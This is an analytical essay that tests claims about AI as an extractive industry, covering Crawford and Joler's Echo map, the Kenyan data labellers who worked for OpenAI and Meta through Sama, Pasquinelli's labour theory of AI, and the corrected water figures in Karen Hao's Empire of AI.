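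Crawford and Joler assembled the map from reports about the industries that a device like the Echo draws on, rather than by tracing the parts of an actual Echo. They explain that they had little choice because supply chains are hard to trace. Intel, which had more than 19,000 suppliers, needed over four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Smelters also mix new ore with recycled metal, after which nobody can tell the two apart. The map is therefore good evidence about how the electronics industry works, but it cannot show whether a particular mine supplied Amazon.

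### How to get 700,000 years

In the essay, Crawford and Joler write that a child working in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made in a day. They took the child's wage from a 2016 Amnesty International report, which found that cobalt miners earned about a dollar a day and that some were as young as seven. Bezos's figure, an average of $275 million a day in the first months of 2018, came from a *Time* article that cited the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. At a dollar a day, earning $275 million would take 275 million days, or about 753,000 years.

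The arithmetic is right, but it compares a wage with the growth of a fortune. Bloomberg's index estimates what people own, and Bezos's wealth was mostly Amazon shares, whose price was rising fast. In the last three months of 2018 the price fell by about a quarter, and the same method would have given him an enormous negative income. Investors valued Amazon mainly for its shops and cloud computing business, so very little of the gain came from the Echo. The link to cobalt is also weak. Manufacturers use cobalt in rechargeable batteries, but the Echo plugs into the wall and only its portable base has a battery.

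The map makes a better comparison, of pay with pay, in a scale of approximate average monthly salaries down its left side. Users who train Alexa for nothing, landfill workers in India and miners in the Congo are at the bottom, and American chief executives and machine learning engineers are in the upper part. The scale ends at $16,200 a month. A miner on a dollar a day makes about $30 a month, so the gap is still severe, at roughly 540 to one.

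### From one speaker to all of AI

According to the Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data*, the Echo project led Crawford to the wider study that became *Atlas of AI*. In the book, Crawford (2021) visits a lithium mine in Nevada, an Amazon warehouse and the archive of secret documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and uses them to argue that AI as a whole is "an extractive industry". The argument contains three claims of very different strength.

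The mildest version of the claim is that AI depends on material things: minerals, fuel, buildings and human work. This is hard to dispute, but terms like "the cloud" encourage people to forget it.

Crawford's second claim is that the costs fall on people who do not benefit. She writes that the industry never bears the true costs of mining, and that AI takes information and resources "from those least able to resist". The evidence is strong for particular places. Refining rare earths in Inner Mongolia has produced an artificial lake of toxic waste, and tin mining has wrecked farms, forests and coral reefs on the Indonesian island of Bangka. Her general argument, that mining has been profitable since antiquity only because it does not account for its true costs, is weaker. She supports it with a passage from 1555 in which the mineralogist Georgius Agricola says that mining does more damage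 than its metals are worth, but Agricola was summarising the opponents of mining there, and he went on to answer them. She also says that nobody ever estimated the value of the lost streams and forests. If so, nobody can know that it exceeded the value of the metals in every case, though it surely did in some.

The third claim makes this a theory of AI. Crawford holds that the industry depends on exploitation, and that AI systems "are ultimately designed to serve existing dominant interests" because building them takes so much capital. On this view, cheap labour and free data are part of what AI is, and better management would not remove them.

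Crawford sums up this argument by saying that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The first half restates the claim about materials. Crawford's reason for the second half is that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training or predefined rules, which is an odd test, since people need years of training too. *Book Review*, a critical review on a personal website, replied that nobody was saying that real intelligence had been created. Quite a few researchers would now say that it has, but the argument about extraction does not depend on whether AI is intelligent.

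### Data colonialism and surveillance capitalism

Two other theories from the same period also describe companies as taking data. Readers often confuse them with Crawford's, but the theories differ on what is taken and why taking it is wrong.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, set out her account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). It starts with Google in about 2001. Google had always kept records of people's searches and clicks and used them to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, when investors were demanding revenue, it began using the records to predict which advertisements each person would click. Zuboff calls the data that a company collects beyond what its service needs "behavioral surplus". She argues that companies turn this surplus into predictions and sell them, then begin to steer people's behavior because that is the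 surest way to predict it. Her main concern is the threat to individual autonomy.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias published *The Costs of Connection* in the same year. They argue that companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, as European empires once appropriated land. They mean this as more than a metaphor. In their view, colonialism's function was to seize resources on a vast scale and make the seizure look natural, and data collection serves the same function without the same physical violence.

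*Extractivism at Your Fingertips*, by Chagnon, Hagolani-Albov and Hokkanen, recounts how Couldry and Mejias compare a website's terms of service with the Requerimiento, a demand to accept colonial rule or face violence that Spanish conquistadors read out to people who could not understand it. The comparison is fair on empty consent but much weaker on harm, since people who refused the Spanish could be killed, while a person who refuses an app loses a service. Couldry and Mejias would answer that concentrated economic power now compels people as soldiers did then.

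The three theories can judge the same product differently. Suppose a company sells a heart-rate watch by subscription, without advertising, and uses the readings only to make the watch more accurate. Zuboff would have little to object to, because all the data goes back into the service. Couldry and Mejias would still object, because the company has turned part of its customers' lives into a resource that it controls. Crawford would also ask about the battery and the factory. If every mine were clean and well paid, the argument of her first chapter would no longer hold, but the other two theories would not need to change.

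Zuboff thinks that capitalism took a wrong turn at a particular company and that laws could correct it, while Couldry and Mejias see five centuries of continuity and would not expect a ban on targeted advertising to end it. Their account is easier to apply to today's language models. A company that trains a model on books and web pages and then charges for a chatbot is not selling predictions of its customers' behaviour, so Zuboff's mechanism does not describe it well. But the company has still taken what people wrote and made it a private asset, which fits Couldry and Mejias's account.

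### Would the same map fit a television?

Most of the Echo map would also apply to a television, which needs mines, smelters, poisonous gases, an assembly line, a container ship and a dump. When the map came out, Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) reported that the Echo relied on long supply chains "like previous technology" and that the new element was its demand for personal data. Wharton Magazine's *A Critical Examination of Artificial Intelligence*, an admiring review of Crawford's book, reads it as showing that AI is "a technology like any other". *Book Review* observes that much of the material would also apply to batteries or blockchain. Federico Cugurullo's warm review in a science and technology studies journal groups Crawford's mining chapter with research by geologists and geographers on the supply chains of "smart tech" in general.

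Crawford's own figures also indicate that demand for lithium comes mainly from electric cars. She writes that the Nevada mine is where "the stuff of AI is made", but its lithium goes into batteries, and she reports an estimate that Tesla alone uses half of the world's lithium hydroxide. A phone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium, while a Tesla Model S needs 138 pounds, as much as some 7,000 phones. The 2018 essay gave only seven kilograms for a Tesla, which is still far more than a phone contains. The larger number may be the weight of a lithium compound.

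The essay's best historical example is the telegraph. Victorian engineers insulated telegraph cables with gutta-percha, a latex from a Southeast Asian tree, and stripped the forests of Malaya and Singapore to get it. Crawford and Joler write that a single ton of latex required 900,000 trees. By their own figure of 300 grams per tree, a ton would take about 3,300 trees, and 900,000 is close to the number needed for the whole first transatlantic cable. The deforestation was a disaster even by the corrected figure. But if telegraph construction caused this, extraction is a feature of industrial technology in general, and calling AI extractive doesn't yet identify what is special about AI.

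Crawford and Joler answer that AI differs from other consumer technology because it is built from vast quantities of text, images and video that people made. Crawford adds in the book that data mining "propels" the older kind of mining, since storing and processing the data takes more machines and more energy. Neither answer is circular, and the second can be tested by estimating how much of the demand for each mineral or component would disappear if nobody built AI. The share is probably small for lithium, but it is now large for the most advanced chips, because companies fill entire data centres with hardware for AI. Those data centres also need power and often water. The Echo was a poor example of this demand, and the argument has become stronger since 2018 mostly because the industry has grown.

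Crawford does not divide up the demand in this way, partly because of how she defines her subject. In the book, "AI" means "the massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital". Like Raley and Rhee's broad definition, this one makes it hard to rule anything out. *Book Review* criticises the labour chapter's discussion of TrueTime, Google's system for keeping its data centres' clocks in agreement, because the reviewer could not see how it exploits anybody. Banks and ticket sellers need the system to tell which of two orders came first. Crawford finds the term's breadth useful because it lets her consider mines, data and military power together. She describes the book as a partial account that leans towards Western companies.

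The book says that running a single language model produced more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, but the estimate it relies on was for an automated search through thousands of model designs. The same reviewer points out that the estimate wasn't for running a model, but mistakenly says it was for training one. Google researchers later calculated that the search had emitted about 1/88 of the estimated amount.

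### Taking what nobody loses

Mined ore is gone from the ground, but a photographer still has a photograph after a company copies it. Whether "extraction" can describe both depends on what the word meant before people applied it to computing.

Riofrancos (2020), in *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, traces the concept of extractivism to Latin American activists and intellectuals who were fighting oil and mining projects. They used it to mean the intensive exploitation of natural resources, mostly for export, with little local industry, in enclaves, and in a way that prevents nature from renewing itself. Data collection fits part of this definition, since a company can record people in Nairobi, process the recordings in California and leave no industry behind. But data is not a natural resource, and recording people's speech does not deplete it. Later writers have applied the word to cities,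 stock markets and wind farms, until, as Riofrancos puts it, "Nearly anything, then, can be extracted". A scholar of mining interviewed by Verso says that the concept has mostly existed as "a political slogan", although he wants to widen it further and tie it to the history of capitalism. Gago and Mezzadra (2017), in *A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital*, also argue for a broader concept.

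The Uruguayan scholar Eduardo Gudynas, who did much to develop the concept, objects to extending it beyond natural resources. Chagnon and colleagues report his view that this makes the concept less useful for description and analysis, and so gets in the way of finding alternatives. They reply that the logic and the mindset matter more than the particular resource, which doesn't help much, because *Book Review* found the word "logic" hopelessly vague in Crawford. They also reply that the two kinds of extraction are physically connected, since collecting data drives demand for devices, cables and power. That is true, but it only shows that collecting data causes mining.

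Chagnon and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say what they think is wrong with data extractivism. In their account, its hallmark is the absence of meaningful agreement, since a user must accept terms that few people read or go without the service. That argument holds even though data is copied rather than taken away. Copying can also do economic harm. An illustrator whose pictures help to train an image generator keeps every picture, but she loses control over their use and may lose income if customers turn to the generator.

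"Extraction" describes what is done to minerals, often with a judgement attached, but when applied to data it is almost entirely a judgement that somebody took something without proper consent or payment. That judgement is right in many cases, but it needs an argument each time, and the word's association with mining tends to make it seem settled in advance. Sue Halpern, in a review that Crawford quotes on her website, writes of "dehumanizing extractive practices", and few readers would take "extractive" as neutral there.

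Crawford's argument doesn't require anything to be used up, because she pairs extraction with abstraction. A company takes a picture out of its setting and treats it as interchangeable raw material. In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, Jansen and Pooley find the same connection in a book by the law professor Frank Pasquale and explain it sympathetically. Datasets, such as police photographs in a face-recognition database, lose all trace of the lives they came from, and systems that people helped to build then interview or police them. This harm is real and specific to data, but it is quite different from the harm of mining lithium. In *AI as extraction*, Beer likes how the word makes AI concrete, but remarks that Crawford's atlas is "itself extractive" of relations that usually stay hidden. If a scholar who reveals a supply chain is also extracting, the word no longer distinguishes the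 companies being criticized from their critics.

### Repair or refusal

The political response to exploitation depends on whether it is essential to AI. If it isn't, the remedies are higher wages, mining rules that companies cannot evade, and licences for data. If it is essential, only less AI would help, and Crawford ends the book with a call for a "politics of refusal".

The strongest evidence against her third claim would be an AI industry that paid its full costs and still worked. Nobody has built one, but parts of it look affordable. A phone battery usually contains under ten grams of cobalt, which cost less than a dollar even at the peak price of 2018, so manufacturers could pay far more for it without customers noticing. In 2025 a group led by EleutherAI, a non-profit research organisation, trained two language models with seven billion weights each only on public-domain and openly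 licensed text. They performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, which were trained on text without such restrictions. Open text may not be enough for the largest models, which need far more data, but companies can also buy licences.

The harms of cobalt mining and of copying writers' work look fixable, so Crawford's claim that AI depends on them seems too strong. Her defenders can fairly ask why so few companies have paid for decent treatment if it is this cheap. The likely reason is that nobody with the power to insist on it has done so, which is a large part of her argument. But that is a reason to give miners, data workers and writers more bargaining power, which they could use whether or not AI is extractive by nature.

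## Kenyan data workers and the theory that AI is built from human labour

The people who prepare training data are anonymous in the Echo map. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described one group of them for TIME magazine, using payslips, contracts and interviews with four workers. The group did data work, which is the paid labelling, rating, filtering and writing of the material that models learn from.

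OpenAI needed the Kenyan workers because GPT-3, which had learned from internet text, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks. There was far too much training text for people to clean by hand, so OpenAI trained a second model, a detector, on passages that people had labelled. A labeller marks a passage as, say, sexual violence, and training adjusts the detector to bring its answers closer to the labellers'. OpenAI put the detector into ChatGPT to catch harmful replies before users saw them. The labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data.

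From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs labellers in Nairobi and markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words long. At 250 passages, they would have about two minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70 passages a shift, or nearly eight minutes each.

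All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man abusing an animal in front of a child. They said counselling was rare because managers wanted output, and that it did not help. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. After delivering the images, Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects eight months ahead of schedule, but its managers told workers that this was because TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook.

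### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, about 11% of what OpenAI paid. Quality analysts, who checked the juniors' labels, could earn up to $2, or 16%. Sama itself put pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, or 12% to 30%, but would not say which jobs paid the top rate.

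These shares understate what Sama spent on labour, since the $12.50 also had to cover tax, benefits, premises and supervisors, and Perrigo does not report how much was profit. The contracts were worth about $200,000, which paid for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Take-home pay for those hours, at $1.44 an hour, comes to about $23,000. Doubling it would have cost OpenAI roughly another $23,000, plus tax, and within a year investors were discussing valuing the company at $29 billion.

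Sama said it paid well by local standards. Condia reports that the company put its monthly pay at 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323), which it said was more than double Kenya's minimum wage and above a living wage. But Kenya has no single minimum wage, so the comparison depends on the job chosen. Perrigo chose a receptionist in Nairobi, whose legal minimum was $1.52 an hour. Legal minimums usually count pay before tax, so the gap between that and a labeller's take-home pay of $1.32 is smaller than it looks. The workers reported basic pay of 21,000 shillings plus a monthly bonus worth about $70 for handling explicit material, a total of nearly 30,000 shillings, which is within Sama's range.

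The comparison with local jobs matters. When Sama told the labellers that it was cancelling the work to protect them, they answered that it was how they fed their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus, nearly 30% of a junior's pay, can be defended as fair compensation for unpleasant work, but only if people know what they are agreeing to. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) reports that four former labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate OpenAI and Sama, complaining among other things that the contracts did not properly describe the job. One of the four, Richard Mathenge, said that the early cancellation left them without an income while they were dealing with serious trauma, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.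 Good local pay is a reason not to abolish such jobs, but companies should still warn people beforehand and provide treatment afterwards.

### The courts and the unions

The Kenyan lawsuits concern a different Sama client, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Sama's moderators reviewed posts for Meta and watched footage of killings, rapes and child abuse in order to remove it. Researchers count this as data work too, partly because moderators' decisions become training data for programs that detect hate speech.

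*Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) recounts the litigation. Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had fired in 2019 after he tried to organise a union, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal, after Meta had closed its Nairobi moderation centre. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A labour judge held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. The ruling matters for data workers generally because the same reasoning could apply to any company that outsources work but controls the tools.

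Mediation failed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal let the cases go ahead in September 2024. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. These rulings do not decide whether Meta or Sama broke the law, and both companies deny wrongdoing.

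Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Of those he evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD at least a year after leaving the job. The 81% figure comes from evidence filed for a lawsuit and has no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but 140 diagnoses at one workplace are still hard to dismiss. Court papers also put moderators' pay at about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 elsewhere. Lower prices in Kenya explain only part of that gap.

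Sama announced in January 2023 that it was giving up content moderation and text work to concentrate on labelling images and video, but this may not have ended its workers' exposure to disturbing material. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, August 2026) reports a new suit by 30 workers. They allege that Sama had them label sexual and violent videos for Meta's AI, including footage from its camera-equipped glasses, and used non-disclosure agreements to silence them. Sama had already announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi that April, after failing to keep a client's work (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

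Clients can leave, which weakens both workers and governments. Thirty-five Kenyan tech workers went to court over a bill that they saw as favouring technology companies. They said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

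Workers have organised anyway. More than 150 of them voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form a union of content moderators, which had about 400 members that October, according to Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023). 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that the Data Labelers Association, a separate Kenyan group, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to the harshest non-disclosure agreements. A strike would be risky for either group because clients can move the work to another country.

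### Workers as researchers

Joan Kinyua, the association's president, describes its founding in *Organizing Across Borders*, part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces. The project is modelled on a 100-question survey that Karl Marx published for French workers in 1880, on the view that only workers could fully describe their own conditions. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, explains how they ran the project. Between 2023 and 2025 they hired 25 data workers from ten countries for 50 to 70 hours each, at €35 an hour, an entry-level researcher's wage in Germany. The workers chose their own questions, learned research methods, interviewed colleagues and decided how to present their findings. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and written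 reports, and lawyers checked each one before publication.

Botlhokwa Ranta, a former Sama moderator, interviewed migrant women about sexual violence and about visas that tied them to the company. During the interviews she learned that some dismissed colleagues were stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped raise the money that got eleven women home. Three moderators of Meta's platforms in Germany made a podcast in which they distorted their voices and spoke German, so that their accents in English would not identify them.

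Outside researchers would struggle to collect such testimony, because non-disclosure agreements make workers afraid to talk to strangers. But the organisers recruited only workers already involved in organising, so the results are good evidence of what happens in these workplaces but weak evidence of how often it happens. Miceli and colleagues also present the project as political action, which is a reason not to expect neutrality.

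### Pasquinelli's theory

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, of Ca' Foscari University in Venice, argues that there are so many workers behind AI because machines copy a division of labour that already exists.

The best example dates from the 1790s, when the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple sums, and several dozen people who needed no higher mathematics did the adding and subtracting. The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do this last job, and designed the Difference Engine for it. The engine took over the lowest position in an organisation that de Prony had already arranged, rather than imitating a mathematician's mind. Babbage generalised this into a rule, and Spring Magazine's *The Eye of the Master*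 gives Pasquinelli's version of it, that a machine "imitates and replaces a previous division of labour".

Babbage also saw that dividing work makes it cheaper. If one expert does everything, the employer pays an expert's wage even for the easy parts. If the work is divided, the employer can buy exactly as much of each skill as each task needs. Pasquinelli concludes that any machine developed from this division of labour contains a ranking of skills and a measure of what they cost.

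Pasquinelli then turns to early socialist writers such as Thomas Hodgskin, who held that all labour is fundamentally mental. A workshop's methods contain knowledge that no single worker has, because it lies in how people cooperate. A machine that reproduces those methods captures this shared knowledge for its owner. Pasquinelli extends the argument to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, an early neural network that learned to classify images. He reads it as a machine for automating the labour of looking. It learned social conventions, since a shape counts as the letter A only because people have agreed that it does. In his summary of *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli concludes that AI is "just the automation of labour at the highest degree".

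OpenAI's detector fits this theory very well. Sama divided the reading of abusive text by subject, and into labelling and checking, with different wages for different parts of the work. OpenAI then trained the detector on the labels to automate the reading. The detector reproduces the pooled judgements of a few dozen people applying OpenAI's categories, rather than any individual's mind.

In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri reached a related conclusion by studying people in the United States and India who did small online tasks that customers believed software was doing. One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. The app's identity check fails to match his selfie to the photograph on file, and within minutes a woman in Hyderabad compares the two and decides whether he may work. Gray and Suri argue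 that automation keeps creating such jobs, because each advance leads companies to attempt something that software can't quite finish. They focus on the people who do this remaining work, whereas Pasquinelli tries to explain where a machine's design comes from. They are also more reformist than Pasquinelli. Some of the workers they studied valued the flexible hours, and the book recommends benefits that follow workers from job to job.

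### Does the theory explain neural networks?

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, complains that the book never shows concretely how relations between workers and employers drive the design of AI. The connection is clear for the Difference Engine, because Babbage knew of de Prony's workshop and said he was copying it. It is not clear for the perceptron, which Rosenblatt, a psychologist, presented as a model of the brain. Pasquinelli's evidence that the perceptron copies social cooperation is largely that the two look alike.

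In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, Pasquinelli replied that Kohlbry was faulting him for a lack of fieldwork that the book never promised. This answers Kohlbry's remark that the book does not set out to amplify the voices of exploited workers, but not the remark about causes. In the same reply, he criticises scholars who see a likeness between money and thought and infer that one produced the other. He writes that analogy belongs at the beginning of a hypothesis. This rule is sensible, but his own account of neural networks doesn't clearly meet it.

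Marziali (2025), in a review also titled *The Eye of the Master*, finds that Pasquinelli's book moves too quickly through political history and wonders whether its theory would hold up against workers' everyday practices. Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3*, a satire written as instructions to a chatbot, accuses Pasquinelli of deciding the politics of AI in advance by starting from a nineteenth-century theory. Tarnoff, in *Ben Tarnoff on AI*, recalls research by the historian David Noble that fits Pasquinelli's theory only in part. Noble found that American factories after the Second World War bought automatic machine tools partly to control workers, as the theory would suggest, but also out of fascination with automation and fear of falling behind.

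### Expensive experts and automatic grading

Perrigo's story describes the industry in 2021. Language models can now do much of the sorting that Sama's teams did, and OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it was using GPT-4 to apply its own moderation rules. Companies increasingly pay for specialist knowledge instead. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 general labellers while planning a large increase in specialists. Mercor, an American firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and programmers to train models, said that autumn that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average, about sixty times a junior labeller's take-home pay at Sama.

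Some training needs no human raters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that improved by attempting mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, without anyone writing or rating the reasoning steps.

This weakens the claim that AI depends on cheap labour, at least for the most advanced models. Miceli and colleagues cite an estimate that data work takes about 80% of the hours spent on AI development, but the estimate dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about the industry now. Cheap labour has not disappeared, though, as Sama's 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 show. Gray and Suri would also expect the human tasks to move and change rather than vanish.

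Pasquinelli's theory also covers well-paid labour. A cardiologist whom a company pays to write a checklist for grading answers about chest pain is dividing her own judgement into pieces that a program can apply, much as de Prony divided the calculation of logarithms. Systems trained with automatic grading are harder for the theory to explain. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games, and R1-Zero found its own routes to correct answers. A defender can correctly reply that R1-Zero had first learned from text that people wrote, and that people also wrote the problems, but this only shows that human work supplied the starting material. The theory makes the stronger claim that the machine takes over a way of working that people had already organised, and nobody has identified one for these systems.

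## The water figure in "Empire of AI" and what data centres use

In November 2025 a blogger checked the arithmetic behind one of the most widely read claims about AI's water use. Anyone can do this, because claims about water rest partly on arithmetic, while claims about mines and labelling offices rest mostly on testimony and documents from particular places.

The figure came from *Empire of AI* (2025), a best-selling book by the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI and the industry around it. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, and a chapter called "Plundered Earth" extends the comparison to land, minerals and water, much as Crawford did in *Atlas of AI*. Part of the chapter concerns Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, Chile, where Google applied to build a data centre in 2019 during a severe drought. MOSACAT, a group of local water activists, read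 all 347 pages of Google's filing and found that the company planned to use an estimated 169 litres of drinking water a second at the centre. Hao wrote that this could be more than a thousand times what the whole population of Cerrillos used.

### Litres or cubic metres

Hao gave the calculation in an endnote. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so 169 litres a second comes to about 5.33 billion litres a year. Her figure for the town's consumption in 2019 was 5,097,946 litres, which makes the ratio about 1,045.

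In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the blogger Andy Masley divided the town's water by 365 days and 88,000 residents. This leaves each person about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing. The average Chilean gets about 180 litres a day from the mains.

In the comments under the post, Hao and Masley traced the number to SMAPA, the local water agency, which had given it in answer to a freedom-of-information request. Hao wrote that it had seemed strange to her too. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked SMAPA whether it meant cubic metres and never got a reply, so they relied on other journalists and organisations, who corroborated the figure. These people may have seen the same document. Masley answered that SMAPA used cubic metres in every other document he could find, and that 5.1 million cubic metres would give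 each resident about 155 litres a day, close to the national average. SMAPA's exact figure, 5,097,946.72, is also more plausible in cubic metres, because no water company measures a town's consumption to the nearest hundredth of a litre.

A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the households of Cerrillos used about 5.1 billion litres and the ratio is about 1.05. Hao (2025) announced the correction that December, after her collaborator confirmed the error, and took full responsibility for the mistake. She now writes that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. Masley praised her for her directness.

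### Why Masley's ratio is 0.22

In his original post, Masley put the ratio at 0.22. He and Hao disagree mainly about how much water the centre would have used, and slightly about how to count the town's water use.

Hao multiplies the 169 litres by every second of the year. Masley treats it as the most that Google would be allowed to draw, on the hottest day with every server running. He looked at Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw about the same amount and used only about 20% of it in a year. From this he guessed that the Chilean centre would need about a million gallons a day, or 1.39 billion litres a year. (He printed 1.77 billion, an arithmetic slip, but either number rounds to the 3% that he uses next.)

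Hao counts only household water use in the town. Masley counts all the water the system sells, to businesses as well as homes, across an area of about 650,000 people. The centre would have added about 3% to those sales, equal to the share of 19,500 people, or 0.22 times the town's population of 88,000.

| Calculation | Centre's yearly use | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the book | 5.33 billion litres | 5.1 million litres (wrong unit) | 1,045 |
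| Hao, corrected | 5.33 billion litres | 5.1 billion litres, homes in Cerrillos | 1.05 |
| Masley's centre, Hao's town | 1.39 billion litres | 5.1 billion litres, homes in Cerrillos | 0.27 |
| Masley | 1.39 billion litres | 88,000 people's share of all water sold | 0.22 (0.19 without rounding) |

Hao defends using the maximum because scientists don't agree on how much to discount it, and because companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did when it sought permission from the government of Aragon, in Spain, for its three existing data centres to use 48% more water. These reasons justify the word "could", but data centres don't run at their maximum all year. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that an American data centre typically uses three to ten times as much water on its busiest day as on an average day, or a little over twice as much if it relies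 on conventional cooling towers. If 169 litres a second was a true peak, the centre would have used between a tenth and a half as much water as the town's households.

Masley's number falls within that range, though one of his arguments for it is weak. He argues that Cerrillos is cooler than The Dalles, but he seems to have compared an average daily high in Oregon (88°F) with a day-and-night average in Santiago (71°F). Summer afternoons in Santiago usually reach the mid-80s.

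Google never built the centre as planned. It halted the project in 2024 after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, according to a WIRED article that Undark republished.

Masley thinks the correct numbers make the chapter's story false, because a centre that takes a modest share of the water and brings in taxable industry looks like ordinary trade. I would separate how much water Google wanted from who got to decide, which the chapter treats as one issue. The thousandfold figure was the most dramatic evidence about the amount, and it no longer stands. The chapter's case about who got to decide has better support. In Uruguay, where Google planned another centre, the environment ministry kept the water figures confidential until the researcher Daniel Pena won a lawsuit in 2023. According to those figures, Google planned to take two million gallons a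 day from the drinking water supply. It later switched to a waterless design a third of the size.

### Water that comes back

Hao's second correction concerns a global forecast. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The forecast comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the group of Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who also worked on *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. It was a forecast of withdrawal, which is all the water that people take from a river, an aquifer or the mains, even if they put it back. Consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. Li and colleagues expected AI to withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027 and to consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about 9% as much. The difference is large because power stations take in enormous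 volumes of water for cooling and return most of it. Hao's text now has "use" in place of "consume".

Masley also says that only 3% of the forecast would be drinking water. He divided a projection for all American data centres in 2028 by a total for AI worldwide in 2027, so the two figures differ in both scope and year. This seems to make his percentage too high, which weakens his own argument. In the paper's figures for an average American site, only 13% of the water consumed evaporates at the data centre itself, which would be about 1% of the water withdrawn.

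### The bottle of water

Ren's group also produced the best-known number about AI and water. The group estimated the electricity an answer takes and multiplied it by the water that evaporates per unit of electricity, both at the data centre and at the power station. A medium-length GPT-3 answer takes about 0.004 kilowatt-hours. Microsoft's American data centres evaporated 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 2.2 millilitres per answer. American power stations evaporate about 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a data centre draws about 17% more electricity than its servers use. That adds 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.14 litres, or 14.7 millilitres. The total is 16.9 millilitres, so a half-litre bottle covers about thirty answers.

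The same answer took 7 millilitres of water in Ireland and 47.5 in Washington state, where much of the electricity comes from dams. The method counts evaporation from the dams' reservoirs. Masley objects that such counts ignore the rain that the reservoirs collect.

In 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, published a much higher estimate of water use per response. It reported that ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4, used 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email, a figure that Fortune and other outlets repeated. Under the 2023 method, that much water implies about 0.12 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for twelve hours. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that a typical GPT-4o query used about 0.3 watt-hours, some 400 times less. By the same method, that is a little over one millilitre of water.

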